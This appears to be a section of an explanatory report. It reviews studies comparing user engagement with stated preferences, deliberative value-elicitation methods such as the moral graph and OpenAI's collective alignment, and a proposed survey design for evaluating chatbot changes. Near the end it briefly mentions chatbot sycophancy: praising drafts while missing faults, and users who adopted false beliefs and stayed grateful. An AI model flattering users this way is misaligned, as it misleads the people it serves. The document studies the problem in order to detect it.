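On social media, researchers can directly compare what people do with what they say they want. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets this system would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. This question is closer to a value change than a thumbs-up is, because "tweets like it" refers to a tendency.

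Users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the ranking chose were much angrier. So people's behavior was a fair guide to what they wanted overall, except when anger drew their attention.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets each reader saw by that reader's own answers and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences, like clicks, can therefore be unfair to others.

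The researchers found a partial remedy. Many tweets had tied scores, and putting the less hostile ones first, instead of breaking ties at random, sharply reduced hostility toward the other side without overriding anyone's stated preferences or adding more tweets from the reader's own side. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already picked half of those for engagement.

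Chatbots are only partly like feeds. People linger on a tweet almost involuntarily, but a thumbs-up takes a small decision, so the gap between what users click and what they want may be smaller for chatbots. A feed also selects from what other people wrote and can select differently for each user, whereas training a chatbot on pooled ratings changes what it writes for everyone. The finding about political tweets is a more useful parallel because it suggests that a signal can look sound on average and still mislead in one kind of conversation. Developers should therefore compare clicks with what users say they want, topic by topic.

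### Deliberating about a model's values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to judge values instead of answers. Their 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three hard questions for a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in replying. If participants offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their lives and what they had paid attention to. It summarized the result on a "values card".

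Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving a user a list of other people's views to helping her work out her own, which participants judged wiser.

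The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which passes support along the arrows. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then D also gains from the support for A. This let the value "informed autonomy", which women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rise toward the top as more people took part, whereas it slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. These results are impressive for such divisive questions, and the method gets much closer than a click to what people think a model should favor.

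But the stories are a serious weakness, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change of values seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore read a case for the change and none against it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. The finished graph had almost no contradictions, which could reflect agreement among the participants or only a consistent bias in GPT-4's stories. Showing some participants an equally plausible story for the opposite change would help distinguish these explanations.

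Participants endorsed values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely. It could also mean that the cards were so easy to agree with that participants endorsed them regardless of the situation. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved of a diagram without seeing how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

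OpenAI, which supported that project, later gathered opinions on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

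OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the document. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, an AI model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the AI rankings closer to the human ones. After an internal review, OpenAI said it would adopt some of the proposals in the next version. It deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

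Participants' explanations give OpenAI much more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do. But participants ranked answers, and OpenAI inferred what they would think of a rule without checking the final proposals with them. OpenAI acknowledges that certainty would require "going back to ask humans directly about the proposed change". It adds that participants didn't weigh one principle against another, so someone could, for example, favor allowing erotica without considering children's safety.

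In February 2025, OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as the model's behavior. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behavior is shaped. That is an ambitious aim for a method that OpenAI says still needs to give people more context and more time to deliberate.

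### Asking about the change itself

A developer could combine the better parts of these methods. Suppose it wants the tenant's chatbot to be more encouraging about drafts. In tests, the new version praises more and points out 60% of serious faults, down from 80%. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit about 1,100 users at random, along with a separate group of people who receive letters and emails that others wrote with the chatbot's help.
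2. Have the users work on their own drafts with each version for two weeks, in random order and without labels.
3. Explain the change to both groups. Show them pairs of answers picked at random, some cases where a missed fault caused trouble, and the best arguments on each side, written by people who hold them.
4. Ask the users which version they want for themselves, and ask everyone which should be the default.
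5. For the next month, give a random half of the users the version they chose for themselves and the other half the old version. Then ask everyone again.

The fourth step needs two questions because the tenant may want praise for herself and still think that most people need to hear about their mistakes. In the fifth step, the first answer has consequences, since anyone who says they want the franker old version must then use it for a month. This step also helps detect attachment. If support for the new version lasts only among people who are still using it, habit may be the reason.

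The developer needs to test the wording separately. It could tell half the participants that the new version catches six faults in ten instead of eight, and the other half that it misses four in ten instead of two, which is the same fact. If the two halves answer differently, their support isn't firm.

With 1,000 complete responses, a result of 55% has a margin of error of about three points, enough to distinguish it from an even split. The comparison of wordings is less precise because each half has only 500 people, and it would reliably detect only differences well above six points. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished, so the developer should start with more than 1,000 people. At the rate Naveed and Fain paid, about $20 an hour, an hour of questions for 1,100 users would cost about $22,000, not counting staff time or the second group.

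The developer should also track individuals' answers, because a stable total can hide much switching. Suppose 1,000 people are surveyed before and after the final month, and 550 favor the new version in each survey. If 150 switched from yes to no and 150 from no to yes, only 400 favored it both times. Some of that switching is due to carelessness, and the developer could estimate how much by asking a separate group the same question on two consecutive days, when nothing has happened to change their minds.

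Satisfaction shouldn't be the only measure, since some of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs stayed grateful for them. The second round should also ask about results that other people could confirm, such as whether the shop sent a refund or the landlord made the repair. It would also help to ask the people who receive the letters, because the chatbot hasn't been praising their writing.

This would take two months, which is too slow for a company like Cursor that may revise its model every five hours. A developer would have to reserve it for changes that shift a known tendency and use quicker signals for the rest. The developer would also have to measure that tendency first, which OpenAI had not done for sycophancy before the April 2025 update.
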